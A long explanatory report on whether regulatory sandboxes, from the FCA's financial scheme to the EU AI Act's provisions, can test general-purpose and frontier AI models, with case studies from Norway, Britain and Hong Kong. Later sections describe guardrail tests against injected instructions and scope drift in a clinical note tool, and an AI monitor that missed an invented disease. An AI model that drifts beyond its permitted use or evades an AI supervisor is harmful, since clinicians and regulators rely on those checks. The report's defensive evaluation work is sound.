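# Can regulatory sandboxes handle general-purpose and frontier AI models?

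## How regulatory sandboxes work and how general-purpose models differ

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision, on agreed terms and often with some relief from rules or penalties. Financial regulators set up the first ones, for products such as payment apps and automated investment advice. Governments now offer sandboxes to companies that make artificial intelligence (AI). Can a trial designed for one product in one market also handle an AI model that does many jobs and reaches users worldwide?

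The British scheme is the place to start, since many countries copied it.

### A trial from application to exit

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, proposed its sandbox in November 2015 and took the first applications in June 2016. Its report to the Treasury, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), describes two problems firms faced with new products. Start-ups had to pay for and obtain a licence, which the FCA calls authorisation, before they could find out whether anyone wanted their product. Firms that already had a licence worried that the FCA would later object to a new product and penalise them for it. A sandbox would let both groups try the product on a limited number of real customers first.

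In one early trial, a firm wanted to offer people moving house a guarantee that it would sell their old home within 90 days or, failing that, lend them 95% of its market value interest-free. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) only outlines this trial, but the general procedure is well documented.

An applicant must meet five criteria, and the FCA's current *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* differ little from the original ones. The product must fall within the FCA's remit and be meant for customers in the UK. It must be new, and it must offer consumers a clear benefit. The firm must be ready to test, with a defined proposal and a testing plan that has objectives and measures of success. The firm must also need the sandbox, so having a large compliance department or an FCA supervisor who could already answer its question counts against it. The FCA accepted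 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two rounds, and 41 of those 50 had tested or were testing by October 2017.

Each accepted firm gets a case officer and agrees with the regulator on the trial's purpose, maximum size, duration and customer protections. The EU's AI Act calls such an agreement a sandbox plan. For most start-ups, the FCA wrote the size limit into the licence, a restricted authorisation that allowed the firm to do business only up to the volumes in its plan. The 2015 report argued for keeping trials small to avoid putting the financial system at risk, as well as to protect individual customers.

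The main danger in the house-moving trial was easy to identify. The firm might promise more loans than it could fund, so the FCA made it hold enough capital above the legal minimum to cover its commitments on houses it failed to sell in time. Other trials had their own safeguards. For example, firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.

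Besides granting a restricted licence, the FCA could give a firm individual guidance on how a rule applied, waive or modify a rule, or send a letter promising not to take enforcement action over the test. Only the waiver helped a firm whose test would break a rule, and the FCA could not waive requirements that came from EU law. The letter bound only the FCA, so it did not limit any liability the firm had to its customers.

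Trials normally run for about six months. Every firm has to prepare an exit plan so that it can stop at any point without stranding its customers, and one firm in the first year used its plan when too few people signed up. The house-moving firm found more demand than it had expected and used customers' reactions to test different prices. Under the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a firm has three months after its trial to submit a final report, and a firm with a restricted licence applies to have the restrictions lifted. In the EU's version, the regulator writes the final report, called the exit report.

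Those findings are commercial, which is typical. Many firms joined the sandbox to learn whether customers would adopt a product and whether the technology worked on a small scale. The developer of a leading AI model needs little help from a regulator to gauge customer demand.

### Sandboxes in law and sandboxes in engineering

The FCA's scheme is one version among many. Sandboxes have no universally accepted definition, according to *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on policy. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) describes a sandbox as a controlled environment in which businesses test innovative products with real consumers under relaxed regulatory conditions. It is temporary, keeps some safeguards in force, and does not guarantee participants a licence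 afterwards. However, the toolkit notes that some sandboxes offer no exemptions and rely on supervision and close dialogue with the regulator.

"Sandbox" also has an older meaning, which AI developers still use. Programmers used the word for an enclosed space in which software can run without touching anything outside it, and financial regulators borrowed it from them, as the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) recounts. When a company reports that it ran a model in a sandbox, it usually means an isolated computer system, with no regulator involved. "Test environment" is a clearer name for that. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for the EU, between a legal sandbox under a public authority and a technical one outside the formal legal framework.

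Regulatory supervision and an isolated computing environment can each exist without the other. The house-moving firm dealt with real customers and real houses under a regulator's supervision, and its trial didn't require an isolated computer. In 2015 the FCA also suggested an industry-run "virtual sandbox" where firms could try products on shared data without entering the market. It saw no risk to customers there, but expected to have less oversight of the testing.

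The double meaning also makes the statistics harder to interpret. The most recent global count is in *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) by the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank on data policy. It counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, out of 263 sandboxes of every kind in 93 countries. National bodies run 72 of the 90, local bodies run 11, and 7 span several countries. In January 2025 the think tank had found 31 national AI sandboxes in 23 countries, so the national figure has more than doubled in about eighteen months, though a wider search may explain part of the rise.

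The total of 90 includes schemes that test AI alongside other technologies, such as Japan's, which also covers blockchain and robotics. It also includes test environments. The Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* (2026) classifies 46 as regulatory, 15 as operational (places to work with data and computing equipment) and 13 as a mix of the two, and leaves 16 unclassified. Regulators therefore have a supervisory role in between 59 and 75 of the 90.

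### A model, a chatbot and a bank

Most of the confusion about whether sandboxes suit AI comes from using one word for several different things. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and go into many different products. For example, a large language model trained on text and computer code can translate, write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, and companies other than its developer can build it into their own products.

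The developer then adds a chat window, user accounts and filters, and offers the result to the public as a chatbot. The chatbot is an AI system, meaning a usable product or service built on one or more models. A bank licenses the chatbot and sets it up to answer customers' mortgage questions. This mortgage assistant is also an AI system, with a much narrower use.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model loses the label as better ones overtake it. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's legal term for a risk of large-scale harm from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Bad mortgage advice from the bank's assistant would not qualify, however much it cost the bank, but an ability to help attackers break into the software of many banks at once plausibly would. The model would have that ability regardless of how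 the bank used it.

### What the design takes for granted

The FCA's procedure suits the house-moving guarantee because the product's purpose and the location of its customers are known, any harm is small enough for someone to pay for, the regulator understands the business, and the regulator can relax a rule that stands in the product's way. The FCA never listed these five conditions as assumptions, but its criteria and safeguards imply them. The bank's mortgage assistant meets most of them, but the model underneath it meets very few.

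A testing plan needs a known use, because its measures of success depend on what the product is supposed to do. For the mortgage assistant, the bank could count how many answers a qualified adviser would approve. The general-purpose model has no comparable measure, because thousands of products may be built on it and its developer cannot foresee them all. The OECD warns regulators that testing adds little when the eventual applications are unclear or the effects remain volatile and uncertain. A developer could test one application, and the regulator would learn something useful about it but little about the others.

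The product also has to stay the same for long enough to be tested. At the FCA's current pace, the two stages of review take 10 to 15 weeks, preparation about four more, and the test around six months, for a total of nine or ten months. An earlier version of the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* allowed a further six to twelve months for firms that needed a restricted licence. Leading developers release a new version of their models every few months, so the model in a trial could easily be two versions old by the end. Results for one version may not hold for the next.

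A cap on customers works in a financial sandbox because the product serves a known market. The FCA asks whether the customers will be in the UK, and the OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists service to the domestic market among the common entry criteria in European financial sandboxes. The bank can switch on its assistant for 500 British borrowers and keep everyone else on the old telephone line. A general-purpose model reaches very many users in many countries, partly through other companies' products, and a British regulator can see and limit only a fraction of that use. If the developer publishes the model for download, nobody can limit its use. A cap is still possible before release, while only the developer holds the model, but a trial at that stage is much less like the real market.

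The extra capital in the house-moving trial worked because the firm and the regulator could calculate the worst-case loss, which was the loans due on the unsold houses. Refunds for lost transfers also rely on the loss being one a firm can pay for. So does a protection the FCA considered in 2015, under which a firm would compensate all customer losses and prove in advance that it had the money. Compensation can deal with most of the harms from general-purpose models too. But if a frontier model helped someone cause mass deaths or bring down a power grid, no reserve would cover the loss, and many of the victims would never have used the model or agreed to any trial.

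**A regulator who understands the product.** Most firms in the first FCA rounds applied new technology to a traditional product, so officials had a fair idea of what a good result looked like. Qualified professionals could also check the results. In one test of automated advice, customers received the software's report immediately but were told not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it and a second message confirmed that it was suitable. The same method would work well for the bank's mortgage assistant. It would not work for the general-purpose model, because no single profession could check answers on mortgages, medicine, contracts and computer code. The OECD noted in 2023 that testing AI products often requires several authorities, and that regulators need technical AI expertise even to decide which applicants to admit. How public institutions could build the expertise to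 supervise sandboxes with frontier-level systems was still an open question at an OECD event in November 2025.

Sandboxes suit products held back by a rule that the regulator can relax. The OECD wants regulators to confirm, before they set up a sandbox, that they have the power to grant an exemption and that regulation is what holds innovators back, through costly compliance, legal uncertainty or an outright ban. A shortage of money or expertise does not count. Finance fits this well because so much of it requires a licence, but the fit was imperfect. Some early participants in the FCA's sandbox wanted to underwrite insurance but could not meet the initial requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small test, so they had to act as intermediaries for an established insurer.

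The bank's assistant is subject to these financial rules, so a waiver or a no-enforcement letter could be useful to the bank. But in most countries a company needs no licence to release a general-purpose model, so a regulator has no restricted licence to grant the model's developer at the start of a trial and no restrictions to lift at the end. The developer may be unsure how existing law on privacy, copyright or liability applies to its model, but a regulator can help with that by giving guidance, which doesn't require a trial. A sandbox has more to offer where the law puts duties directly on the developers of such models, as the EU's AI Act now does.

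## Whether EU sandboxes admit models or only systems built on them

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, but it opens its sandboxes to AI systems. The rules on models and sandboxes are in different chapters, and mostly different authorities apply them. A developer can therefore have duties for a model but no sandbox in which to test whether the model meets them.

### Separate chapters for systems and models

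The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by level of risk. The European Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models. As the European Parliamentary Research Service explains in *AI Act* (2025), the law now regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities.

Software that ranks job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk because of its purpose. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, must show among other things that the software is accurate enough and that people can oversee it. The provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, and have a policy for respecting copyright. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model and reduce that risk.

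National authorities enforce most of the rules on systems, but under Article 88 only the Commission can enforce the rules on models, through its AI Office. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

Under the amended Article 57, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a sandbox is a controlled environment for developing, training, testing and validating innovative AI systems for a limited time before they reach the market. The Act's definitions, printed alongside the next article in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, also refer to systems. "Provider" includes a company that develops a general-purpose model, but "AI regulatory sandbox" means a framework for providers of AI systems to try out a system. A model alone doesn't count as a system.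 According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

So a model developer has to bring a product to a national sandbox. For example, it might turn its model into software that reads X-rays. The national authority can then explain the high-risk requirements and supervise a trial in a hospital. The data protection authority has to take part if the project involves personal data, which is useful because the developer may be unsure whether it can lawfully train on patients' scans. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that a sandbox can be physical, digital or a mix of the two, so the developer doesn't have to move its work onto a government computer. The developer also avoids fines under the Act if it follows the sandbox plan and the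 authority's guidance in good faith.

At the end of the sandbox, the developer receives an exit report and, if it asks, written proof of what it did there. Market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems must take both documents positively into account.

All of that concerns the X-ray software. If the developer asked whether its evaluations of the underlying model met the Act's requirements for systemic risk, the national authority could offer an opinion, but the Commission would not have to agree.

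The timetable also favours systems. Each member state originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up at least one national sandbox, but the deadline is now 2 August 2027. The first high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as the X-ray software, apply from 2 August 2028. A provider of a high-risk system should therefore have a sandbox available before its duties begin. The Commission, however, could enforce the rules on models a year before the national sandboxes were due.

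### A sandbox at the AI Office

The extra year for national sandboxes comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation also lets the AI Office run a sandbox. The Commission had asked for this power in its "digital omnibus" proposal, partly to strengthen coordination between national sandboxes, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

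The new Article 57(3a) allows the AI Office to open a Union-level sandbox for the AI systems that it alone supervises, which are listed in Article 75(1). The list includes systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The July regulation extended this to companies in the same corporate group, so a developer can't change its supervisor by training the model in one subsidiary and selling the chatbot through another. Regardless of who developed the model, the list also includes any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated by the Commission under the Digital Services Act.

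There are four exceptions for systems whose provider made the model, mostly in fields that already have a specialised supervisor:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
- certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide
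- high-risk systems for the administration of justice

The X-ray software falls under the first of these exceptions, so its developer could take it to a national sandbox. If the developer put the same model into a chatbot for the public, the AI Office would supervise the chatbot. The exceptions don't apply to systems in very large platforms and search engines.

Two authorities can also share supervision of a single product. When a bank uses a developer's chatbot, the AI Office supervises the developer as provider, while the national authority supervises the bank as deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system in its work. The AI Office would supervise both companies only if they belonged to the same group. A sandbox trial of the chatbot in a real bank would therefore need both authorities, and Article 57(3a) requires the AI Office to work closely with the relevant national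 authorities.

Article 57(3a) also gives priority access to SMEs and SMCs. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either an annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. For an SMC, the corresponding limits are 750 employees, €150 million and €129 million. This priority is odd for this sandbox because training a general-purpose model and running a platform with a very large audience are both expensive, so many of the systems the sandbox covers belong to some of the largest companies in the world.

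Some small companies meet both conditions. A company could train a modest language model for the Baltic languages and sell a writing assistant built on it. Another could license a model from a large developer and supply a tool that a very large platform builds into its site. Large companies can still apply, and how much small companies' priority hurts them depends on how many small companies want a place.

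The AI Office may open a sandbox but doesn't have to, so it is uncertain whether anyone will get a place. The July regulation sets no date, and as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that the AI Office had decided to open one. Its staff also have other work, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

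### Conditions for entry and exit

The Act leaves the details of admission to the Commission, which published draft rules in December 2025 and adopted the final version on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. The draft covered national and regional sandboxes and one that the EU's data protection supervisor may run for EU institutions. The final version also covers the AI Office's sandbox, according to its recitals as reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page on the EU law. If the AI Office opens a sandbox, it therefore won't have to write the admission rules first.

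The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) required the applicant to be a provider, a prospective provider or the authorised representative of one. The application had to concern an AI system that was not yet on the market or in use, or that was about to undergo "substantial modification". The recitals of the final regulation also describe sandboxes as a place for systems that have not yet reached the market.

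An eligible project then had to compete on at least five selection criteria:

- its need for a sandbox, because of regulatory or other practical difficulties
- how much regulators could learn from it
- its benefit to the public and to EU policy
- its maturity and economic viability
- how innovative the system was

Apart from regulatory learning, these criteria resemble the FCA's. A frontier developer should score well on regulatory learning, since regulators have a lot to learn about its products. It would score worse on need if its difficulty was with the model rules, because a national authority can't settle questions about those.

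In its March 2026 comments on the draft, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) doubted that authorities could judge a project's economic viability at all and pointed out that the criterion wasn't in the AI Act. The recitals of the final regulation discuss maturity but not viability.

Its other suggestion would have brought the sandboxes closer to models. The draft mentioned sandboxes for specific sectors, such as health or transport. The EDPS wanted it to mention sandboxes for specific technologies too, such as large language models. These models sometimes invent facts, whether they are used in hospitals or banks. Regulators running a sandbox for a single sector might notice the errors but miss their cause, which could lie in the model. This is a good argument, but the Commission took up little of it. The final recitals still mention only sector-specific sandboxes, although they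 allow an authority to consider how much a project would add to knowledge of the technology.

Finishing a trial doesn't amount to approval. Under the draft, neither the written proof nor the exit report had the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, the document in which a provider states that its high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. According to the final recitals, leaving a sandbox creates no presumption of conformity. The documents can speed up a conformity assessment, in which a provider demonstrates compliance, but only high-risk systems go through one. Developers of ordinary chatbots or models could show an exit report to an inspector, but they would have no certification process for it to speed up.

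### A startup that builds on another company's model

A startup in Lyon that licenses a large language model and builds a tool to rank job applications is the type of applicant these rules fit best. Because the startup is the tool's provider and has no corporate link to the model's developer, the French authorities supervise it. It can apply to the national sandbox free of charge and with priority, and should have a decision within three months.

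Using someone else's model does not count against the startup. According to the final recitals, a system can be innovative because it applies existing technology to a new use. The sandbox plan would set out the aims, the end date and the legal requirements being examined. The startup could then test whether the tool treats applicants fairly. Under the draft, the company would receive the exit report within two months of finishing.

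Its main difficulty would be the model. If the tool favours men, the cause may be the other company's training data, which the startup can't inspect. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the system's provider. The European Union's July regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, and releasing a general-purpose model under an open-source licence doesn't exempt its developer. The sandbox authority could therefore expect to see some evidence about the model, but it couldn't use the Act's rules on models to make the developer change anything, since only the Commission enforces them.

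The startup's supervisor could also change. If a very large professional network built the ranking tool into its site, the AI Office would take over, and the startup would become one of the small companies with priority in a Union-level sandbox. The same could happen if the startup retrained the model so heavily that the startup became the developer of a new model. Article 75(1) has no threshold for how much retraining that takes.

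### A frontier developer with its own chatbot

A frontier developer that wants to test a chatbot based on its own model has fewer options than the startup. Only the AI Office supervises the chatbot, so the Union-level sandbox is the obvious place to test it, but that sandbox doesn't exist yet.

National sandboxes appear to be closed to this chatbot. The July regulation preserves the member states' power to run sandboxes for AI systems "under their supervision", which this chatbot is not. Article 58 requires sandboxes to be open to any provider of an AI system that meets the criteria, so a national authority could argue that it may admit the developer. But the developer would then get advice on the AI Act from an authority that can't enforce the Act against its chatbot. The developer would do better to join a sandbox under another law, which the AI Act does not affect, such as one in which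 a data protection authority answers questions about privacy.

If the AI Office opens its sandbox, the developer will have to show that its chatbot is new. Many leading chatbots have been on the market for years, and under the draft's test they would need a substantial modification to qualify. It is unclear whether switching to a more capable model would count, because the Act defines a substantial modification partly by what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment, and a chatbot outside the high-risk category never had that assessment. The developer might present the upgraded version as a new system, or apply with an unreleased product, such as an agent that shops for the user.

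Once admitted, the developer might be able to ask about its model as well as its chatbot. Under Article 57(7), the authority gives participants guidance on how to meet the Act's requirements and obligations, and that wording covers more than the rules on systems. During a trial of the chatbot, the AI Office could tell the developer whether it considered the model's safety evaluations adequate. Unlike a national authority, it also enforces the rules on models. This looks like the most realistic way to get a frontier model into an EU sandbox, though the developer would have no right to insist on it. Under Article 58, sandbox results should help with conformity assessment and the voluntary codes of conduct for systems, but the article doesn't mention the duties on models.

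### A developer with a model and no product

Some developers only train models and license them to other companies. No provision expressly settles whether such a developer can enter a sandbox with the model alone, and this is the hardest question about admission.

The best argument for admitting a model comes from the recitals of the implementing regulation, which state that any provider within the scope of the AI Act should be able to apply. Providers under the Act include model developers. The Act also defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as text or predictions. A model running on a server and answering queries arguably meets this definition.

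The case against admitting models is stronger. The definition of a sandbox, the description in Article 57 and the eligibility test in the Commission's draft all refer to AI systems. Recitals help to interpret an EU law, but they can't override its articles. The July regulation's new Article 4a, on the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias, also applies to providers of "AI systems and models". The same legislators wrote only "AI systems" in Article 57(3a), even though they were giving the sandbox to the one body that enforces the rules on models, so the omission looks deliberate.

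The developer could try to turn its model into a system by adding a simple chat window. The Act's recitals give a user interface as an example of what a model needs to become a system, and the Act sets no minimum complexity for the rest. But Article 57 is about systems intended for the market, so an authority would have good reason to turn down a demonstration that nobody intended to sell. Such a project would also score badly on maturity and viability under the draft's criteria.

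A joint application is more promising. Article 58 allows providers of AI systems to apply together with deployers and other relevant third parties, so the Lyon startup could include a model developer as a third party. The developer could supply information about the model, help investigate the tool's mistakes and learn how the model performs at ranking job applications. The trial would still be about the ranking tool. The developer would have to approach the AI Office outside any sandbox for a view on whether the model itself complied with the Act.

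## Limiting a trial of a model that has many uses

A trial of the Lyon startup's ranking tool has an obvious boundary, because the tool only ranks job applications. The language model inside it could also write rejection letters, draft employment contracts or answer medical questions. Regulators have mostly dealt with this by limiting the deployment rather than the model. They pick a few tasks, a group of users and a workplace, and study how the model behaves there. Such trials in Norway, Britain and Hong Kong have produced useful findings, but these cover only a small part of what the models can do, and some findings no longer apply when the model changes.

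### What a sandbox plan limits

A sandbox plan can limit a trial's uses, users, location, data and length, and set conditions for ending it early. Each of these limits works differently when the product has many uses.

If the plan for the bank's mortgage assistant permits only mortgage questions, the bank has to enforce that rule with software, because customers will ask about other things and the model can answer them. A cap of 500 borrowers limits how many people can receive bad advice but not what the advice is about. The type of user may matter more than the number. A trained adviser might notice a wrong interest rate that a first-time buyer would believe, so a cautious plan would start with the bank's own staff.

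The bank can easily limit where the trial runs by switching the assistant on in only one branch. But this limits only the bank's product, and a customer who is turned away can take the same question to a public chatbot that runs on the same model.

Data is harder to limit. Unlike a conventional program, which reads the fields its designers chose, an assistant built on a language model may search every document and email it can open. In practice, the limit is whatever access rights the organisation set up, perhaps years earlier and for other reasons.

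A stopping condition has to be based on something measurable. In the house-moving trial, the FCA could compare the firm's capital with the loans it might have to make. The bank could agree to stop its trial if its advisers rejected more than a certain share of the assistant's answers. Nobody could write a threshold like that for every use of the underlying model, and if the bank stopped, the model would still be in use elsewhere. An end date is the simplest limit, although the model may change before then.

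### Choosing a few uses of an office assistant

*From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) reports that Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run an AI sandbox since 2020 and takes about four projects a year. One participant, NTNU, a university with 9,000 staff and 43,000 students, wanted to know whether it could adopt Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is a very open-ended product that puts a language model into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs and lets it draw on any information the user can open.

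NTNU tested three uses: gathering material and drafting text for a report, writing meeting minutes, and handling cases by email. Datatilsynet needed a clear purpose to analyse, so its exit report, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), narrowed the third use to a hypothetical employee checking whether an emailed application for a master's programme was complete. The project left out sensitive personal data, cloud services in general, transfers of data abroad and Microsoft's own role under data protection law. It therefore examined the university's duties much more closely than Microsoft's.

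Even with three chosen uses, the data was hard to limit. Drafting a report need not involve personal data, but with Copilot it nearly always will, because Copilot looks for related material in the user's emails, chats and calendar. If an old folder of personnel files is open to too many people, Copilot makes the mistake much more visible. NTNU could tighten its access rights and change some settings, but Copilot had no option to block its access to users' mailboxes, and only Microsoft could add one.

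Datatilsynet concluded that nobody could say in general whether using Copilot was lawful. Under data protection law, that depends on what an organisation is using personal data for, and Copilot has many uses. NTNU's privacy assessment covered Copilot as a whole rather than particular uses, and Datatilsynet found that it didn't meet the legal requirements. This is good evidence that a regulator can't assess an open-ended product all at once, at least under a law organised around purposes.

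The authority advised introducing Copilot in small steps, for selected roles and suitable tasks. NTNU did this and decided against a university-wide launch, partly because its own information management wasn't good enough. It published its report, *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024), seven months after Microsoft launched the product. A limited group of testers had used Copilot for a limited period, and the university called its findings a snapshot of a product that was still changing.

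### Keeping a product within its permitted use

The Norwegian project was mainly a legal analysis. Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, has done more measurement in its sandbox, the AI Airlock. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* records that the pilot accepted five of 40 applicants and that four of them finished. One of the products was a Philips tool that uses a language model to write the summary section of radiology reports. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants, each for about six months.

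One of the seven, TORTUS, makes software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts notes for the clinician to check. Its stated purpose is documentation, so the company self-certified it as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. Software that suggested diagnoses might belong in a higher class. The trial tested whether the product stayed within its purpose, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes the company's account of the result.

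TORTUS searched each note for statements that nothing in the consultation supported. A second language model then assessed whether each one could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. If even one could, the company counted the whole note as out of scope. In one example, the software wrote that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos, which could lead a doctor to diagnose the wrong lung disease.

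TORTUS tested two safeguards. One checked the draft against the transcript and removed or corrected unsupported statements. The other screened anything the clinician typed into a box for extra context, looking for out-of-scope requests, such as one for a treatment plan. TORTUS tried both safeguards on real consultations and on simulated ones into which it had inserted test instructions. For the real consultations, it reran the software in the background, so the test didn't change the notes clinicians saw.

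| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Screening of typed context | 42% | 30% |
| Check against the transcript | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

A written statement of purpose didn't keep the model to that purpose. Even with both safeguards on, one in five real notes contained something that could influence care. Screening typed context had no statistically significant effect in real consultations, where clinicians rarely tried to misuse the product.

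But the 39% figure sounds worse than it is. Without safeguards, only about 3% of the text in an average real note had drifted. The MHRA also treats invented statements as a safety risk for the manufacturer to control, and sees a possible change of purpose only where the manufacturer designs or accepts the behaviour. The results also call for caution because TORTUS ran and analysed the tests of its own safeguards, although the regulator advised on the approach.

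TORTUS had planned to study omissions, incomplete recordings and the hundreds of note templates its customers use, but dropped them from the trial to keep the analysis manageable. The trial's accuracy score measured only how much of a note the consultation supported, so a note that left out a patient's allergy could still have scored perfectly.

A product can also leave its permitted use gradually, as its maker adds features. In an AI Airlock workshop exercise, with no live test, participants considered a weight-loss coaching chatbot from Numan, an online health company. They were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise as a wellbeing service, but less so when the imagined chatbot explained a patient's own blood results and remembered the patient's history. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) warns that individually low-risk features can add up to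 a different kind of product. A sandbox plan for such a chatbot should therefore list the features and data it covers, as well as the purpose.

### From drafting documents to taking actions

Hong Kong's sandbox for generative AI is larger and covers one industry. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, runs it with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* (2024) lists ten banks and four technology companies as the first participants. The technology companies included Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, which both develop general-purpose models, but the proposals were for banking tasks, such as helping staff assess loans, check customers' identities and report suspicious transactions.

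The first round ran from early 2025 to 31 October, according to HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025). Some trials changed the model itself. The HKMA (2025) says the trials gave practical lessons on guardrails and on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised material. A bank that fine-tunes a model is testing its own altered version, so it learns even less about the original.

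Most of the headline results were about time saved. Staff could prepare reports on suspicious transactions 30% to 80% faster and process some documents in about five minutes instead of a day, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*. The 30% to 80% range is wide for one task in one industry, so another bank couldn't predict its own saving with much confidence. Faster reports aren't necessarily better, but the banks also tested ways to reduce invented answers, and the HKMA (2025) says several worked.

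The second round was bigger, with 27 uses from 20 banks, chosen from more than 60 proposals. The newest round, which the HKMA announced in August 2026, is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only producing text. The agents will open accounts, make payments and handle insurance claims. The sandbox now also admits financial institutions other than banks.

An agent needs different limits. An employee can correct a model's draft report before anyone relies on it, but when an agent sends a payment, the money may be gone before anyone checks. A plan for a payment agent would have to specify which accounts the agent can use, how much it can send and which payments need a person's approval. These limits may be easier to enforce than a rule about topics, because the bank's payment system can reject any transfer above a fixed amount, whatever the model produces.

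The HKMA also wants to find out whether one AI system can supervise another's actions. NHS England found a weakness in this approach during its AI Airlock trial of a tool that summarises hospital notes. It used a second language model to score the summaries, and the scores didn't change when the team added an invented disease to the notes. NHS England attributed this partly to the summarising model's ability to infer the meaning from context, and partly to neither model having prior information about the disease, which left the second with no basis for lowering the score. The scores fell only after the team removed nearly all the surrounding information. A payment agent and its supervisor could similarly both fail to recognise something unfamiliar, such as a new type of fraud.

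### How far the findings reach

Each of these trials gives evidence about one use in one setting. The MHRA accepts this about its own sandbox, describing the tests in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) as a snapshot of the wider work companies do to validate their products.

TORTUS's results varied with the setting. In tests of the same product, screening typed context helped in simulated consultations but made no measurable difference in real ones. The patients also differed, with infections common in the simulated set and heart conditions in the real one. If results can change this much within one product, a regulator has little basis for applying them to another product that uses the same model, let alone to the model as a whole.

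Officials in Vestland, a county in western Norway, were in close contact with NTNU during its Copilot project, according to Vestland fylkeskommune's *Utdrag fra midtvegsrapport* (2025). They still wrote their own privacy assessment. Vestland fylkeskommune's *Vurdering av personvern* (2025) includes a checklist for each unit's separate assessment, covering what the unit will use Copilot for and how often it should review the risks. The county could learn from NTNU how Copilot searches for information and which problems to expect, but NTNU couldn't tell it whether the county's folders were in order, so the need for another assessment wasn't a failure of the sandbox.

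Bad results from one use of a model are probably a better guide to its other uses than good results are. If a model invents details in hospital notes, a bank using the same model has reason to check its loan files for the same fault. If the hospital finds no invented details, the bank still has to check, because its documents and instructions are different. To trace a fault to the model itself, a regulator would have to compare several products built on it, which the EDPS's idea of sandboxes for specific technologies would make easier. All of these trials would still miss harms too rare to appear in a few hundred consultations.

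### New versions during a trial

The MHRA reports that the six-month schedule put the AI Airlock's second phase under pressure, and that the Airlock's technical experts thought tests should last six to twelve months. But the longer a trial lasts, the more likely the model is to change during it.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models make a good example, since NHS England built its summarising tool on one of them. Suppose a company had applied to a sandbox on the day Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, with a product that used it. At the FCA's current pace, review and preparation take 14 to 19 weeks, which gives the following timeline:

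| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic releases Sonnet 4.5 and the company applies |
| 5 January to 9 February 2026 | The test begins |
| 17 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Sonnet 4.6 |
| Early July to early August 2026 | A six-month test ends |
| Early January to early February 2027 | A twelve-month test ends |

The model would have become outdated one to six weeks into the test. That would have left at least 20 weeks of a six-month trial, or most of a twelve-month one.

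The AI Airlock had the same problem in practice. NHS England used Sonnet 3.7 as its baseline in the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The model was about two months old when the phase began. Anthropic then released Sonnet 4 in May, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, so by the end the baseline was three versions behind.

A sandbox plan could require the company to keep the old version of the model, if the developer lets customers choose a numbered version. This would make the results easier to interpret. But the company would miss improvements, including safety fixes, and might finish the trial with good evidence about a model it was about to replace. Developers also eventually withdraw old versions. NHS England listed the loss of a supplier's support among its reasons for changing models.

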